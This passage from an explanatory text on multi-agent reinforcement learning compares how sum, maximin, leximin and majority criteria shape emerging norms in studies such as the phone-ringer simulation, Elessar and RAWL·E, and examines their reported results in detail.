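Shoham and Tennenholtz also proved that an HCR convention gives each agent a payoff of at least the game's maximin value. This guarantee differs from Rawls's criterion because the maximin value takes the minimum over the other player's possible actions, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, while Rawls's criterion takes it over the people who live under a norm.

In the coordination game, the maximin value is −1, since whichever action an agent chooses, the other may choose differently. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a convention rational if it raises that value. Agreeing on either widget raises it to 1.

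*Heuristic collective learning for efficient and robust emergence of social norms* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2015) uses a game in which the two meanings of maximin favour different actions. Two agents that both choose a, or both choose c, get 10 each, but if one chooses a and the other c, they both lose 30. If both choose b, they get 7 each, and if only one does, both get 0. An agent that wants the best guarantee for itself chooses b, because it can then never get less than 0. Rawlsian maximin favours a norm of a or c because the worst-off agent then gets 10 instead of 7, and maximising the sum of rewards favours the same norms.

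### Voting over best replies

Yu, Zhang and Ren (2014), in *Collective learning for the emergence of social norms in networked multiagent systems*, developed the voting method used in the driving experiments described earlier. An agent estimates the payoff of each action separately for each neighbour and identifies the best action for each one. It then plays the most common of these best actions with all its neighbours and updates its estimates from the payoffs it receives.

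In this vote, the agent casts one ballot per neighbour for the action it judges would give it the highest payoff against that neighbour, so a neighbour's welfare affects the count only through how that neighbour behaves. The ballots are not weighted by the size of the agent's own payoffs. Suppose two agents driving on the left get 1 each, two on the right get 3 each, and a mismatch gives each −1. An agent with seven neighbours on the left and five on the right votes for left, for a total payoff of 7 − 5 = 2. Driving on the right would have given it 15 − 7 = 8.

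In the driving game, where both sides give the same reward, this doesn't matter, and voting helps by filtering out random exploration. Yu and colleagues had agents explore 10% of the time. When agents explored before the vote, one stray ballot rarely changed the result, and the average reward was 0.99. When they explored after it, the reward fell to 0.80, about as expected given that each agent then takes the wrong side 5% of the time. Yu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to ballots about well-connected neighbours. On some networks, agents using either weighted or plain voting received higher rewards throughout than agents that learned from one neighbour at a time.

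Hao and colleagues found that the method succeeded only in coordination games. It failed in games where agents must choose different actions and in games with a high penalty for a mismatch, such as the one with the loss of 30. They fixed this by having each agent learn separately for each of the two roles in a meeting and by giving extra weight to actions that had often produced the highest payoff seen so far. The improved method still combined the replies by majority vote, but payoff size now had more influence on each reply.

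### When the majority and the sum disagree

Majority rule differs from both the sum and maximin because it counts how many agents prefer each norm. Suppose there are ten agents, seven of type 1 and three of type 2. Under norm X, each type 1 agent receives 2 and each type 2 agent receives 0. Under norm Y, they receive 1.9 and 2 respectively. The majority prefers X by seven to three. The total is 14 under X and 19.3 under Y, and the lowest payoff is 0 under X and 1.9 under Y, so the sum and maximin both favour Y. In a move from Y to X, the seven type 1 agents gain 0.7 in total and the three type 2 agents lose 6. The sum protects the minority here as well as maximin does, although maximin is the criterion usually associated with protecting minorities.

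Neither learning method is sure to select the majority's favourite. Suppose a mismatch gives both agents −1. A type 2 agent's best reply to a neighbour using X is then X, because matching gives it 0 rather than −1. Once agents have learned their best replies, both types vote for whichever norm most of their neighbours use, and either norm can win. Under HCR, the size of the payoffs matters more. If half the population uses each norm, a type 2 agent averages −0.5 per meeting from X and 0.5 from Y, while a type 1 agent averages 0.5 and 0.45. Type 2 agents using X soon build up losses and switch, which moves the population towards Y. X could still take hold after a large early lead, since no agent gains by being the only one to switch.

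If X takes hold, it passes Shoham and Tennenholtz's test of rationality when the test is applied to each type separately. Without a convention, type 2 agents could guarantee themselves only −1. Under X they get 0, which is still far less than they would get under Y.

### Agents with different tastes

*Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) studies a richer version of this conflict. In it, 24 agents live among 685 berry plants in five colours. An agent gets a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Agents can replant unripe berries in a different colour, and berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour. Everyone therefore gains if one colour spreads, but each agent gains most if that colour is its favourite.

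In one experiment, the 11 agents that preferred red were the largest group but only 46% of the population. The other three groups had 5, 4 and 4 members. At first, each group planted the colour it preferred. Later the agents that preferred blue, and then those that preferred yellow, learned to plant red.

If the whole field were one colour and every agent ate one berry, the total reward would be 35 for red, 28 or 29 for another group's favourite, and 24 for the fifth colour, which nobody preferred. The sum therefore favours red. Maximin ranks all five colours equally because some agent gets 1 under each, while leximin favours red because fewer agents get 1 under red than under any other colour. The drift to red is consistent with the sum, leximin and a simple count of supporters, so we cannot tell from it which of them the learning process resembles.

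A second experiment distinguishes better between headcount and intensity. Sixteen agents got 2 for their favourite colour, and Köster and colleagues varied the reward v that the other eight got for theirs. With one berry each, the majority's colour has a total of 32 + 8 = 40 and the minority's has 16 + 8v, so the sum favours the minority's colour once v exceeds 3, while a headcount always favours the majority's. In the simulations, the minority could shift the plants towards its colour when its taste was very intense. This happened because a higher reward gave the minority more reason to plant, not because the agents weighed one another's gains and losses, so the outcome need not change at the same value of v as the sum.

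Some outcomes had little to do with anyone's welfare. With four equal groups, the brightest colour spread furthest, apparently because the agents' visual networks respond more strongly to it. When all the plants started yellow and every agent preferred red, the agents largely left the field yellow, although red would have given each of them twice the reward per berry. Every criterion favours red in that case. Even agents with identical tastes did not make the field uniform when they started with five colours. Once about 58% of the plants shared a colour, each agent did better by eating and leaving the planting to others.

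### Taking turns

Suppose norm X gives a payoff of 2 to each of the seven type 1 agents and 1 to each of the three type 2 agents, while norm Y gives them 1 and 2 respectively. The population could also alternate between the two norms.

| Norm | Type 1 (seven agents) | Type 2 (three agents) | Total | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 13 | 1 |
| Alternate | 1.5 | 1.5 | 15 | 1.5 |

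If X and Y are the only options, the sum and the majority favour X, and maximin ranks them equally. Leximin also favours X, because only three agents get the lowest payoff under X, compared with seven under Y. A designer who compared only these two norms would see no conflict between the sum and leximin. If agents can also alternate between X and Y, maximin and leximin favour taking turns, while the sum and the majority still favour X.

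More generally, if the population follows X for a share q of the time, type 1 agents average 1 + q and type 2 agents average 2 − q. The total is 13 + 4q, which is highest when the population always follows X. The lower of the two averages is highest at q = 1/2. Compared with always following X, equal turns reduce the combined payoff of the seven type 1 agents by 3.5 and raise that of the three type 2 agents by 1.5. As in the door-holding example, maximin favours alternation only if it applies to average payoffs over time, because somebody still gets 1 in any single round.

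HCR and voting over best replies would not reliably produce such a rotation, because both select a single action from past experience and cannot time a joint switch. A designer could create the rotation with a norm such as "use X in odd rounds and Y in even rounds", provided all the agents can tell which round it is. Agents may find it harder to learn to switch together. Köster and colleagues tested a version in which they filled the 24 places at random from 12 trained networks, so the most popular taste varied between episodes. The agents could have gained by adopting a different colour to suit each group, but they did not learn to.

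## The phone ringer: norms learned from summed stakeholder payoffs

In the learning methods described so far, agents learn only from their own payoffs. Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022), in *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, built agents that can also count the payoffs of everyone else their actions affect. Each agent decides whether its user's phone should ring or stay silent. The stakeholders, whose payoffs depend on this decision, are the user (the callee), the caller and any neighbours within earshot. Agents that add up all these payoffs are rewarded according to the sum criterion, which can favour a different action from maximin for one kind of call.

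### If-then norms and how agents learn them

Each agent stores its norms as rules, such as "if the caller is a family member, ring". The conditions can refer to the callee's location, the caller's relationship to the callee and the urgency of the call. An agent starts with no rules. When it has too few for a situation, it makes new ones by turning some features of the situation into a condition and choosing an action at random.

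The agents learn with an adapted version of XCS, a reinforcement learning method that works on rules. Each rule has a predicted reward and a fitness, which measures how accurate its predictions are. When a call comes in, an agent does the following:

1. It finds all the rules whose conditions hold.
2. For each action, it combines the predicted rewards of the rules that support it, giving fitter rules more weight.
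3. It usually takes the action with the highest value, but sometimes explores.
4. It turns the resulting payoffs and sanctions into a reward, and uses this to correct the predictions of the rules that supported the action.

The correction works like the one in the driving example.

A genetic algorithm searches for new norms. It draws 30% of the rules that supported the chosen action, and the two fittest become parents. Their two offspring mix the parents' conditions, and random mutations add or remove a condition, so "if the caller is a friend and the call is urgent, ring" can become "if the call is urgent, ring". A general rule can also replace a narrower one that predicts less accurately. Fitness measures accuracy, not the size of the reward, so the search favours norms with predictable results, even bad ones. The size of the reward matters when the agent chooses an action.

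Other agents can sanction a decision they disagree with. Suppose Alice's phone rings in a meeting because a family member is calling urgently. Bob's agent follows the norm "ignore calls during a meeting", so it sanctions Alice's agent. In one version of the simulation, Alice's agent can explain itself by sending the norms that supported ringing. Bob's agent weighs the ones it also follows against the norm that Alice's agent broke. If it would have let the phone ring too, it doesn't sanction Alice's agent.

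Explanations of this kind came from an earlier version of the ringer simulation. In *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (2018), Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues had agents reveal the circumstances of a call when they broke a norm. In large networks, about 83% of agents judged an action acceptable, compared with 64% when agents relied on sanctions alone.

### Payoffs and emerged norms

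The agents move between homes, parties, meetings, a library and an emergency room. At each step, an agent has about a 5% chance of calling another, which is equally likely to be a family member, a friend, a colleague or a stranger. The callee and the caller receive these payoffs:

| Who gets the payoff | Type of call | Ring | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callee | Casual, from family, friend or colleague | 0.50 | 0.00 |
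| Callee | Urgent, from family, friend or colleague | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Callee | Casual, from a stranger | −1.50 | 1.50 |
| Callee | Urgent, from a stranger | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Caller | Casual | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Caller | Urgent | 1.00 | −1.00 |

A neighbour's payoff depends on whether the callee's agent does what the neighbour expects:

| Where the neighbour is | Action expected | Action not expected |
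|---|---|---|
| Emergency room, library or meeting | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Home or party | 0.67 | −0.33 |

Neighbours who receive no explanation expect a phone to ring at home and in the emergency room and to stay silent elsewhere. If they receive one, what they expect depends on whether their agents accept the reasons given.

Agrawal and colleagues created different societies by changing the weights in the sum of payoffs. Selfish agents counted only their own payoff, pragmatic agents counted everyone's equally, and considerate agents counted only other people's. In a mixed society, half the agents were pragmatic, a quarter were selfish and a quarter were considerate.

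They also compared three kinds of agent. The first followed a fixed list of norms and chose at random when these conflicted. The second evolved its own norms but could not explain its actions. The third evolved its own norms and could explain its actions. In the pragmatic society, the three kinds scored 0.68, 1.21 and 1.94 for social experience, which is the weighted total of the stakeholders' payoffs. Agents that explained themselves therefore did better by the sum criterion, but this total does not measure how evenly the agents shared the gains.

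The norm "always ring" emerged in the pragmatic society, where 91.2% of agents adopted it. In the selfish society, 90.2% adopted "ignore casual calls from strangers", because these are the only calls for which the callee gets a higher payoff by ignoring them. Under "always ring", the callee takes such a call and gets −1.5 instead of 1.5.

### A stranger's casual call in a library

Suppose a stranger makes a casual call to someone in a library, where k neighbours accept that the phone should ring. If there is at least one neighbour, the payoffs are:

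| Action | Callee | Caller | Each neighbour | Total | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | k − 1 | −1.5 |
| Ignore | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 − k | −1 |

The two totals are equal when k is 1, and the sum favours ringing when k is greater than 1. With ten neighbours, the total is 9 for ringing and −9 for ignoring. Maximin favours ignoring the call for any number of neighbours, because ringing gives the callee −1.5, which is lower than anyone's payoff from ignoring. With no neighbours, the lowest payoff from ignoring is the caller's −0.5.

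This is a calculation from the payoffs Agrawal and colleagues published, not a result of their simulations. They did not simulate maximin agents. They measured social experience, adoption and how often others saw an action as complying with the norms, but not the lowest payoff.

Compared with silence, ringing lowers the callee's payoff by 3 and raises the caller's by 1 and each neighbour's by 2. This is a small example of the objection that maximising the sum can sacrifice a minority. But a crowded library is a weak case for maximin, because with ten neighbours, raising the lowest payoff by 0.5 lowers the total by 18.

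None of the three sets of weights is equivalent to maximin, because fixed weights favour a particular role, while maximin depends only on the lowest payoff, whoever receives it. In the library, a considerate agent would always let the phone ring, because it ignores the callee's loss. A selfish agent would ignore the call, which is also the maximin choice, but only because its own user would do worst if the phone rang. If a friend made a casual call and the neighbours wanted silence, a selfish agent would still let the phone ring for a payoff of 0.5. Maximin would favour silence, because the lowest payoff would then be −0.5 instead of −1.

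The conflict between the sum and maximin depends on two features of the payoffs. The first is that the neighbours accept the ringing. If they expect silence, ringing totals −1 − k and ignoring totals 1 + k, so both criteria favour ignoring. Once "always ring" has spread, however, a neighbour who follows it gets 1 from the noise instead of −1, so the norm scores higher under the sum criterion as it spreads. A good explanation may well make a ringing phone less annoying, but it seems unlikely to make the noise as welcome as silence was before.

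The second feature is the callee's large loss. Agrawal and colleagues also give alternative payoffs in which the callee gets 0 for taking a stranger's casual call and 0.25 for ignoring it, as in the 2018 simulation. Ringing then has a total payoff of k + 0.5 and a lowest payoff of 0, while ignoring has a total of −0.25 − k and a lowest payoff of −1. Both criteria favour ringing, so the designer can remove the conflict by changing these two payoffs.

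### How several neighbours count

The calculation adds each neighbour's payoff separately, as the sum criterion requires. Agrawal and colleagues say only that agents use a weighted sum of the payoffs "received by each stakeholder", without explaining how to combine several neighbours' payoffs. The 2018 paper is also ambiguous, because it defines social experience as a weighted sum but describes pragmatic agents as using the average payoff of all stakeholders.

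The reported social experience of 1.94 is higher than any single payoff in the tables, so it cannot be a plain average. The simulation may have averaged the neighbours' payoffs and then added the result to the callee's and the caller's. The total for one call could then never exceed 3. If ten neighbours counted separately, a single casual call from a friend in the library would total 11 when the neighbours accepted the ringing. The 2018 results also fit this reading. Ajmeri and colleagues tested societies of 1,000 agents with an average of 10 or 50 people in each family, friend and coworker circle, and social experience was 2.19 in both. Adding every neighbour separately should have produced higher scores in the larger circles.

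If we average the neighbours' payoffs into one term, ringing and ignoring each have a total payoff of 0 in the library example for any k of 1 or more. The pragmatic agents would then be indifferent between the two, while maximin would still favour ignoring.

The "always ring" norm fits this reading less well. At home, with neighbours who accept the ringing, the payoffs from a stranger's casual call would total −0.33 if the phone rang and 0.67 if it didn't, so pragmatic agents would have a reason to learn an exception. Some may have held both the general norm and the exception. It is unclear from the published description whether the pragmatic agents ever faced the trade-off in the library table.

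### Worst-off role or worst-off person

The callee has the lowest payoff when the phone rings, but each agent in the simulation is sometimes a callee, sometimes a caller and sometimes a neighbour. As in the door-holding example, maximin can therefore favour one action in a single call and another over many calls.

Suppose ten people share the library, so that each call has a callee, a caller and eight neighbours. Suppose also that they make ten calls, all between strangers, and that each person is the callee once, the caller once and a neighbour eight times. If the phones always ring, each person gets −1.5 + 0.5 + 8 = 7. If the agents ignore every call, each person gets −7. Maximin favours ignoring the call when applied to a single call, but over all ten it favours ringing, as the sum does.

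Maximin can start to favour ringing as early as the second call. If the two calls have different callees, nobody gets less than −1 in total from ringing, even someone who is the callee once and the caller once. If the agents ignore both calls, anyone who is a neighbour both times gets −2. But if the same person is the callee twice, that person gets −3 from ringing, and maximin still favours ignoring.

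A longer period therefore helps only if the roles rotate enough. Let c be the share of calls that go to the person called most often, who is a neighbour for the rest. When the phones ring, this person averages 1 − 2.5c per call. When the agents ignore the calls, someone who is always a neighbour averages −1. Maximin favours ringing if c is below 80% and ignoring if it is above. A receptionist who takes 90% of the calls would remain the worst-off person however long the period.

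Philosophers disagree about whether lifetime totals are the right thing to compare. McKerlie notes that on the common view that people's lives as a whole should be equally good, great inequality at a particular time isn't necessarily unjust. In one of McKerlie's examples, old people live in miserable retirement homes while the young live in comfort, but everyone spends part of their life in each condition. Their lives are equally good overall, yet something still seems wrong. Kappel argues in *Equality, Priority, and Time* that such objections should change how we account for our concern with equality, rather than make us revise the lifetime view.

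The longer period seems right for the ringer, because a callee can put up with one unwanted call in return for benefits on other days. Offsetting a missed call from a dying parent against a hundred quiet afternoons would be harder to justify. The length of the period should depend on whether later gains can make up for a loss, not just on whether their total is larger.

An agent that judges fairness over a period needs to remember past payoffs. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) studies decisions whose fairness depends on past events, and distinguishes fairness over the long term from fairness at every moment or at regular intervals. In the library, checking fairness after every tenth call would allow ringing, but checking after every call would rule it out from the start, because the first callee's payoff would be −1.5.

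Remembering every past payoff can make learning infeasible over long periods. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes a compromise in which older payoffs gradually lose weight. Suppose that all earlier payoffs keep a fraction g of their weight with each new call in the library. If the phones ring, a long-standing neighbour who becomes the callee scores g/(1 − g) − 1.5. If the agents ignore the calls, a long-standing neighbour scores −1/(1 − g). The first score is higher when g exceeds 0.2, so even a short memory makes maximin favour ringing in this case.

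### Elessar: combining total loss with the largest loss

In *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020), agents instead weigh total benefit against the largest individual loss within each decision about who can see a user's location. Each person affected rates how well every option serves four values (pleasure, privacy, recognition and security) and weights each value. The agents then choose with VIKOR, a method for decisions with several criteria.

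For each person and value, VIKOR calculates how far an option falls short of the best one available:

loss = weight × (best rating − actual rating) / (best rating − worst rating)

If all the options have the same rating, the loss is 0. S is the sum of an option's losses, and R is the largest of them. Elessar treats S as a measure of group utility and R as the largest individual regret. It then combines them:

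Q = λ × (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min) + (1 − λ) × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

The minima and maxima are taken over the available options, and a lower Q is better. The designer chooses λ between 0, where only the largest loss matters, and 1, where only the total loss matters. If the two best options have similar scores, the agent may choose either, unless the one with the lowest Q also has the lowest S and R.

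Ajmeri and colleagues illustrate the method with Frank, a student who meets his uncle Harold in Times Square. Frank has promised to keep his mother, Grace, informed of his whereabouts, and he enjoys sharing his location widely, but Harold cares a great deal about privacy. The table gives their values for S, R and Q with λ = 0.5, and each person's weighted total utility, calculated from the same ratings.

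| Share with | S | R | Q | Frank's utility | Harold's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Common friends | 6 | 4 | 1.00 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Grace only | 5 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

If the agent considered only total loss, it would share the location with everyone. But this would cause a loss of 4 to Harold's privacy, so Q favours sharing only with Grace as long as λ is below 0.75.

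Ajmeri and colleagues link this procedure to Rawls's maximin, but maximin applied to the two people here favours the opposite choice, sharing the location with everyone. Frank's utility is only 0.5 when Grace alone can see his location, whereas neither of them gets less than 1.5 when everyone can. Sharing only with Grace gives the higher total utility, 8 compared with 6.5.

The difference arises because R is the largest loss on any single value, not the largest total loss to a person. When only Grace can see the location, Frank loses 2 on pleasure, 2 on recognition and 1 on security. His losses add up to 5, which is more than Harold loses under any option, but R counts only 2. Even a version of VIKOR that compared people's total losses would not be maximin, because a person can be far from their best outcome and still be better off than everyone else. In this example, Elessar protects Harold's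 most strongly held value, which may be the right decision about privacy but isn't the maximin criterion.

In the simulations, the method did tend to raise the lowest payoffs. Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students about sharing their location and used the answers to create a society of 580 agents. They compared Elessar with three other strategies, including one that chose the policy preferred by most of the people affected. In the mixed society, average utility was 1.305 under Elessar and 1.276 under the majority strategy. The lowest utility in an interaction averaged −0.568 under Elessar and −1.154 under the majority strategy.

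The majority strategy had a higher average utility than Elessar only in the society where most people were relaxed about privacy, by 1.387 to 1.383. Its average lowest utility there was −0.921, compared with −0.667 for Elessar, so Elessar improved the outcome for the worst-off by 0.254 while lowering average utility by 0.004. This comparison does not test the sum against maximin. Ajmeri and colleagues equate the majority strategy with utility maximisation, but it cannot have been maximising the sum in the other three societies, because Elessar had a higher average in each of them.

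They also measured the lowest utility separately for each interaction, but fairness over windows of 100 steps, as the reciprocal of the gap between the best-off and worst-off users' accumulated utility. Elessar had the highest fairness in all four societies, and changing the window length did not alter the ranking of the strategies. One possible reason is that people in this simulation keep the same attitudes to privacy, so a cautious user among relaxed ones faces the same conflict repeatedly, whereas a callee in the library is usually someone else's neighbour by the next call.

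## RAWL·E: agents rewarded for helping the worst-off

Elessar considers individual losses in each decision, but its agents do not learn from experience. RAWL·E, a method by Woodgate and colleagues, builds maximin into agents that learn. An agent that raises the lowest well-being in its group gets a small addition to its reward, and one that fails to help may get a deduction. Woodgate and colleagues call this a self-directed sanction because it affects only the agent that generates it. They compare the addition to happiness at helping others, and the deduction to guilt.

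### One time step

The agents live on a grid where berries grow. They can eat berries, carry them or throw them to one another. Woodgate and colleagues define an agent's well-being as the number of time steps, or days, it has left to live:

well-being = (health + 0.1 × berries carried) / 0.01

Eating a berry adds 0.1 to an agent's health, and each step takes away 0.01, so a berry is worth ten days, whether the agent has eaten it or is still carrying it.

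At each step, a RAWL·E agent does the following:

1. It observes its own health and berries, the distance to the nearest berry and the well-being of every agent.
2. It moves one square, eats a berry or throws one. A neural network estimates the long-term reward of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.
3. It picks up any berry it can harvest at its location, loses 0.01 health and receives its ordinary reward.
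4. It compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after its action. The sanction is +0.4 if the minimum has risen, and 0 or −0.4 if it has not.
5. It adds the sanction to the ordinary reward, stores the experience and adjusts the network using a random batch of 64 stored experiences.
6. It records what it did as a behaviour, such as "if health is high, throw", and updates the behaviour's fitness.

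The network does the same job as the running estimates in the driving example, but it can also handle situations that differ from any the agent has met.

Suppose four agents have well-being of 25, 15, 12 and 5, and the first throws a berry to the last. Ignoring the day that passes, their levels become 15, 15, 12 and 15. The minimum rises from 5 to 12, so the first agent gets a sanction of +0.4. If the agent with 12 had thrown the berry instead, the minimum would have fallen to 2. The total is 57 in every case, because a throw only moves ten days from one agent to another.

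The fitness of a behaviour depends on how often the agent has used it, the reward it brought and its age:

fitness = number of uses × reward × (decay rate)^age

Every ten steps, an agent whose list of behaviours has grown too long drops the least fit. A behaviour enters a common list of norms once at least 90% of agents share it, which in a group of four means all of them.

In the published algorithm, the network alone chooses each agent's actions, so neither list affects what the agent does next. Agents also don't punish one another for breaking norms. They come to behave alike because they learn from the same rewards and affect one another's supply of berries, so a norm here is a shared habit.

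### Two berry harvests

Woodgate and colleagues tested the agents in two settings, each with four agents and 12 berries at the start. In the capabilities harvest, agents move freely on an 8 by 4 grid, but short agents can see only the berries on the ground and tall agents only those in trees. In the allotment harvest, the grid is 16 by 4 and each agent can pick berries only in its own plot. Some plots grow more berries than others. In both settings, agents can throw berries across the grid, and a new berry grows whenever an agent eats one.

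They compared a society of RAWL·E agents with a baseline society of agents that use the same kind of network but have no sanction. The two kinds of agent received these rewards:

| Event | Baseline | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Survives the episode | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Finds a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Eats a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Throws a berry to another agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries to eat or throw when it cannot | −0.2 | −0.1 |
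| Dies | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Raises the minimum | 0 | 0.4 |
| Fails to raise the minimum | 0 | −0.4 |

A baseline agent with one berry gets a reward of 1.0 for eating it and 0.5 for throwing it. A RAWL·E agent gets 0.8 for eating it, but 0.9 for throwing it if this raises the minimum. The sanction, added to the ordinary reward for throwing, makes helping the worst-off the better choice, at least in immediate reward.

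### Higher minimum, higher total

Each society played 2,000 test episodes, each ending after 50 steps or when all the agents had died. The table gives the averages, with effect sizes in the columns headed d.

| Measure | Capabilities: baseline | RAWL·E | d | Allotments: baseline | RAWL·E | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 3.71 | 7.18 | 10.82 | 3.09 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 0.45 | 51.5 | 59.8 | 0.64 |
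| Gini index of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.58 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.58 |
| Fewest berries eaten by an agent | 3.62 | 3.98 | 0.15 | 3.79 | 4.50 | 0.27 |
| Total berries eaten | 16.52 | 16.96 | 0.04 | 18.94 | 20.60 | 0.14 |
| Gini index of berries eaten | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 1.32 |
| Length of episode | 38.07 | 40.50 | 0.18 | 47.36 | 48.19 | 0.11 |

In the allotments, RAWL·E raised the minimum well-being by half and the total by 16%, and it halved the Gini index, a measure of inequality. The gains in the capabilities harvest were smaller. Woodgate and colleagues attribute this to the smaller grid, where agents had to get around one another to reach the berries. They report a significant rise in total well-being only for the allotments. They found no significant difference in the minimum or total number of berries eaten in either setting.

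The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. Woodgate and colleagues plot the minimum at each of the 50 steps after combining all the episodes, and the standard deviations seem to measure variation along these curves, not differences between episodes. In the baseline allotments, for example, the fewest berries eaten by an agent averaged 3.79, with a standard deviation of 2.43. A count that climbed steadily from 0 to 7.6 during an episode would have the same average and a standard deviation of about 2.2. A value of d above 3 therefore probably doesn't show, as it normally would, that nearly every RAWL·E episode had a higher minimum than nearly every baseline episode.

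If this reading is right, the lack of a significant difference in berries eaten is also only weak evidence that the hungriest agents ate no more under RAWL·E. In the allotments, the agent that ate least got 19% more berries under RAWL·E. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance across 2,000 independent episodes, but a test on 50 points along a rising curve could easily miss it.

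The units are puzzling as well. Woodgate and colleagues give each agent a starting health of 5.0 and subtract 0.01 per step, so an agent could live for 500 steps without eating. Yet the average total for all four agents was below 60 days. Many episodes also ended early, although no agent should have been able to starve within 50 steps. The listed parameters evidently don't match the runs that produced the results. The comparison can still hold if both societies faced the same conditions, but we can't tell how many berries an extra 3.64 days represents.

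It isn't obvious why the total rose, since throwing a berry to another agent doesn't change it. One possibility is that new berries grow only when agents eat, so moving berries from a well-stocked agent to one that will soon eat them lets more grow. Another is that the agents that receive berries live longer and keep foraging. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

### More throwing, under broader conditions

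In both settings, RAWL·E agents used norms of throwing berries more often than baseline agents did. The average number of uses was 26.58, compared with 14.61 for baseline agents, in the capabilities harvest and 41.94, compared with 26.32, in the allotments. Woodgate and colleagues report small effect sizes for these differences, 0.25 and 0.26, but the averages and standard deviations they list imply medium ones, about 0.64 and 0.54.

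The fitness of the throwing norms rose too, from 25.61 to 57.62 and from 46.5 to 64.34. This is weaker evidence of a change in behaviour, because fitness includes the sanction. A RAWL·E agent receives 0.9 for a throw that raises the minimum, while a baseline agent receives 0.5, so throwing would have a higher fitness among RAWL·E agents even if they threw no more often.

The conditions of the norms also became broader. Woodgate and colleagues summarised the norms by merging those that led to the same action. For instance, if agents without berries always moved, whatever else was true of them, the merged norm was "if no berries, move". In the capabilities harvest, RAWL·E agents had the merged norm "if high health, throw", while the baseline society's throwing norms applied only to narrower combinations of conditions.

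A broad norm covers more cases where help is needed, but also some where it isn't. "If high health, throw" doesn't depend on anyone else's well-being, so an agent following it might throw a berry to the second-best-off agent and leave the minimum unchanged. The other norm that Woodgate and colleagues highlight, which requires the neighbour's well-being to be low, is closer to maximin. Their list of actions has only one throw, not one for each possible recipient, so it is unclear how an agent directs a berry to the worst-off.

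### What the comparison can show

The baseline agents pursue their own rewards, which include 0.5 for throwing a berry. They do not maximise the group's total well-being, so their lower minimum is not evidence against the sum criterion. In *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate (2025) describes the result more narrowly, as higher fairness and social welfare than in societies of agents that don't implement maximin. Comparing the two criteria requires a third society with a sanction based on total well-being. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) later made this comparison in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*.

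The harvest is also an easy case for maximin. In the five-agent example, the others lost 12 when the lowest payoff rose by 4. Here the thrower loses exactly what the recipient gains, so a throw can raise the minimum without changing the total. The sum criterion favours the throw if it also leads to more foraging later. A version in which half the thrown berries were lost would be a harder test, because each throw would lower the expected total while still giving the worst-off a chance of gaining.

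The comparison does not isolate the effect of the sanction, because the RAWL·E agents' other rewards also differed. Woodgate and colleagues cut these agents' rewards for finding and eating berries from 1.0 to 0.8 so that the sanction would not give them more reward overall. But a larger reward would not have automatically raised the societies' scores, which were measured by well-being and berries eaten. The cut did change the agents' incentives. Without any sanction, throwing a berry earns a baseline agent half as much as eating it, but earns a RAWL·E agent 62.5% as much. RAWL·E agents also lose less when they try to throw and fail. These changes may therefore explain some of the extra throwing. Running agents with the lower rewards and no sanction would show how much.

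### Two versions of the penalty

Woodgate and colleagues describe the penalty in two ways. In the equation that defines the method, with v for the lowest well-being in the group, the sanction is:

- +0.4 if v after the action > v before it
- 0 if the two are equal
- −0.4 if v after the action < v before it

In the description of the experiment, an agent gets −0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but chose another action, and 0 if it had no such chance. The full table of rewards lists 0 for making no difference to the minimum and −0.4 for not improving it, so it doesn't make clear whether the penalty applies only when the agent could have raised the minimum.

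Suppose a healthy agent carries several berries past a neighbour that is close to death, and moves on. The minimum hasn't changed, so the equation gives a sanction of 0. Under the experiment's description, the agent gets −0.4 for missing a chance to help. An agent that eats its only berry instead of throwing it to the worst-off gets 0.8 under the equation and 0.4 under the description, so it has a much stronger reason to throw the berry under the description.

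The two versions also treat hunger differently. Every agent loses a day at every step, so the minimum tends to fall even if nobody does anything wrong. Under the equation, a worst-off agent that takes one step towards a distant berry lowers the minimum and gets −0.4, even though the move is sensible. If the agents compare the minimum across a whole round of moves, they all get this penalty when nobody helps the worst-off, and they all get credit when somebody does. Under the experiment's description, agents are not penalised for hunger they cannot prevent.

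Both versions ignore the size of a change. An agent receives the same positive sanction of 0.4 whether it raises the minimum by half a day or by nine days. Like maximin, both versions also give no credit for helping only one of several agents tied for worst-off. If two agents have 3 days left and the other two have 30 each, throwing a berry to one of the hungry agents leaves the minimum at 3, so the thrower gets no positive sanction. Leximin would count the throw as an improvement. If the two well-off agents each threw a berry to a different hungry agent, they would rescue both, but only the second thrower would receive the 0.4.

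The description doesn't make clear whether an agent that dies and disappears from the grid still counts in the minimum. If it doesn't, the minimum rises to the level of the next-worst-off agent, and whoever acted at that moment could get a positive sanction. Counting dead agents as having zero days left would remove this reward for letting the worst-off die. But the minimum would then stay at zero for the rest of the episode, and the survivors would get no positive sanction for helping one another.

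### What the agent has to know

To calculate the sanction, an agent must know the well-being of every other agent. The simulation provides this information, which is easy with four agents whose health is measured the same way. In a larger system, agents might have to ask one another, and an agent that wanted more berries could understate its well-being. Woodgate and Ajmeri suggest future work on estimating others' well-being from local information alone.

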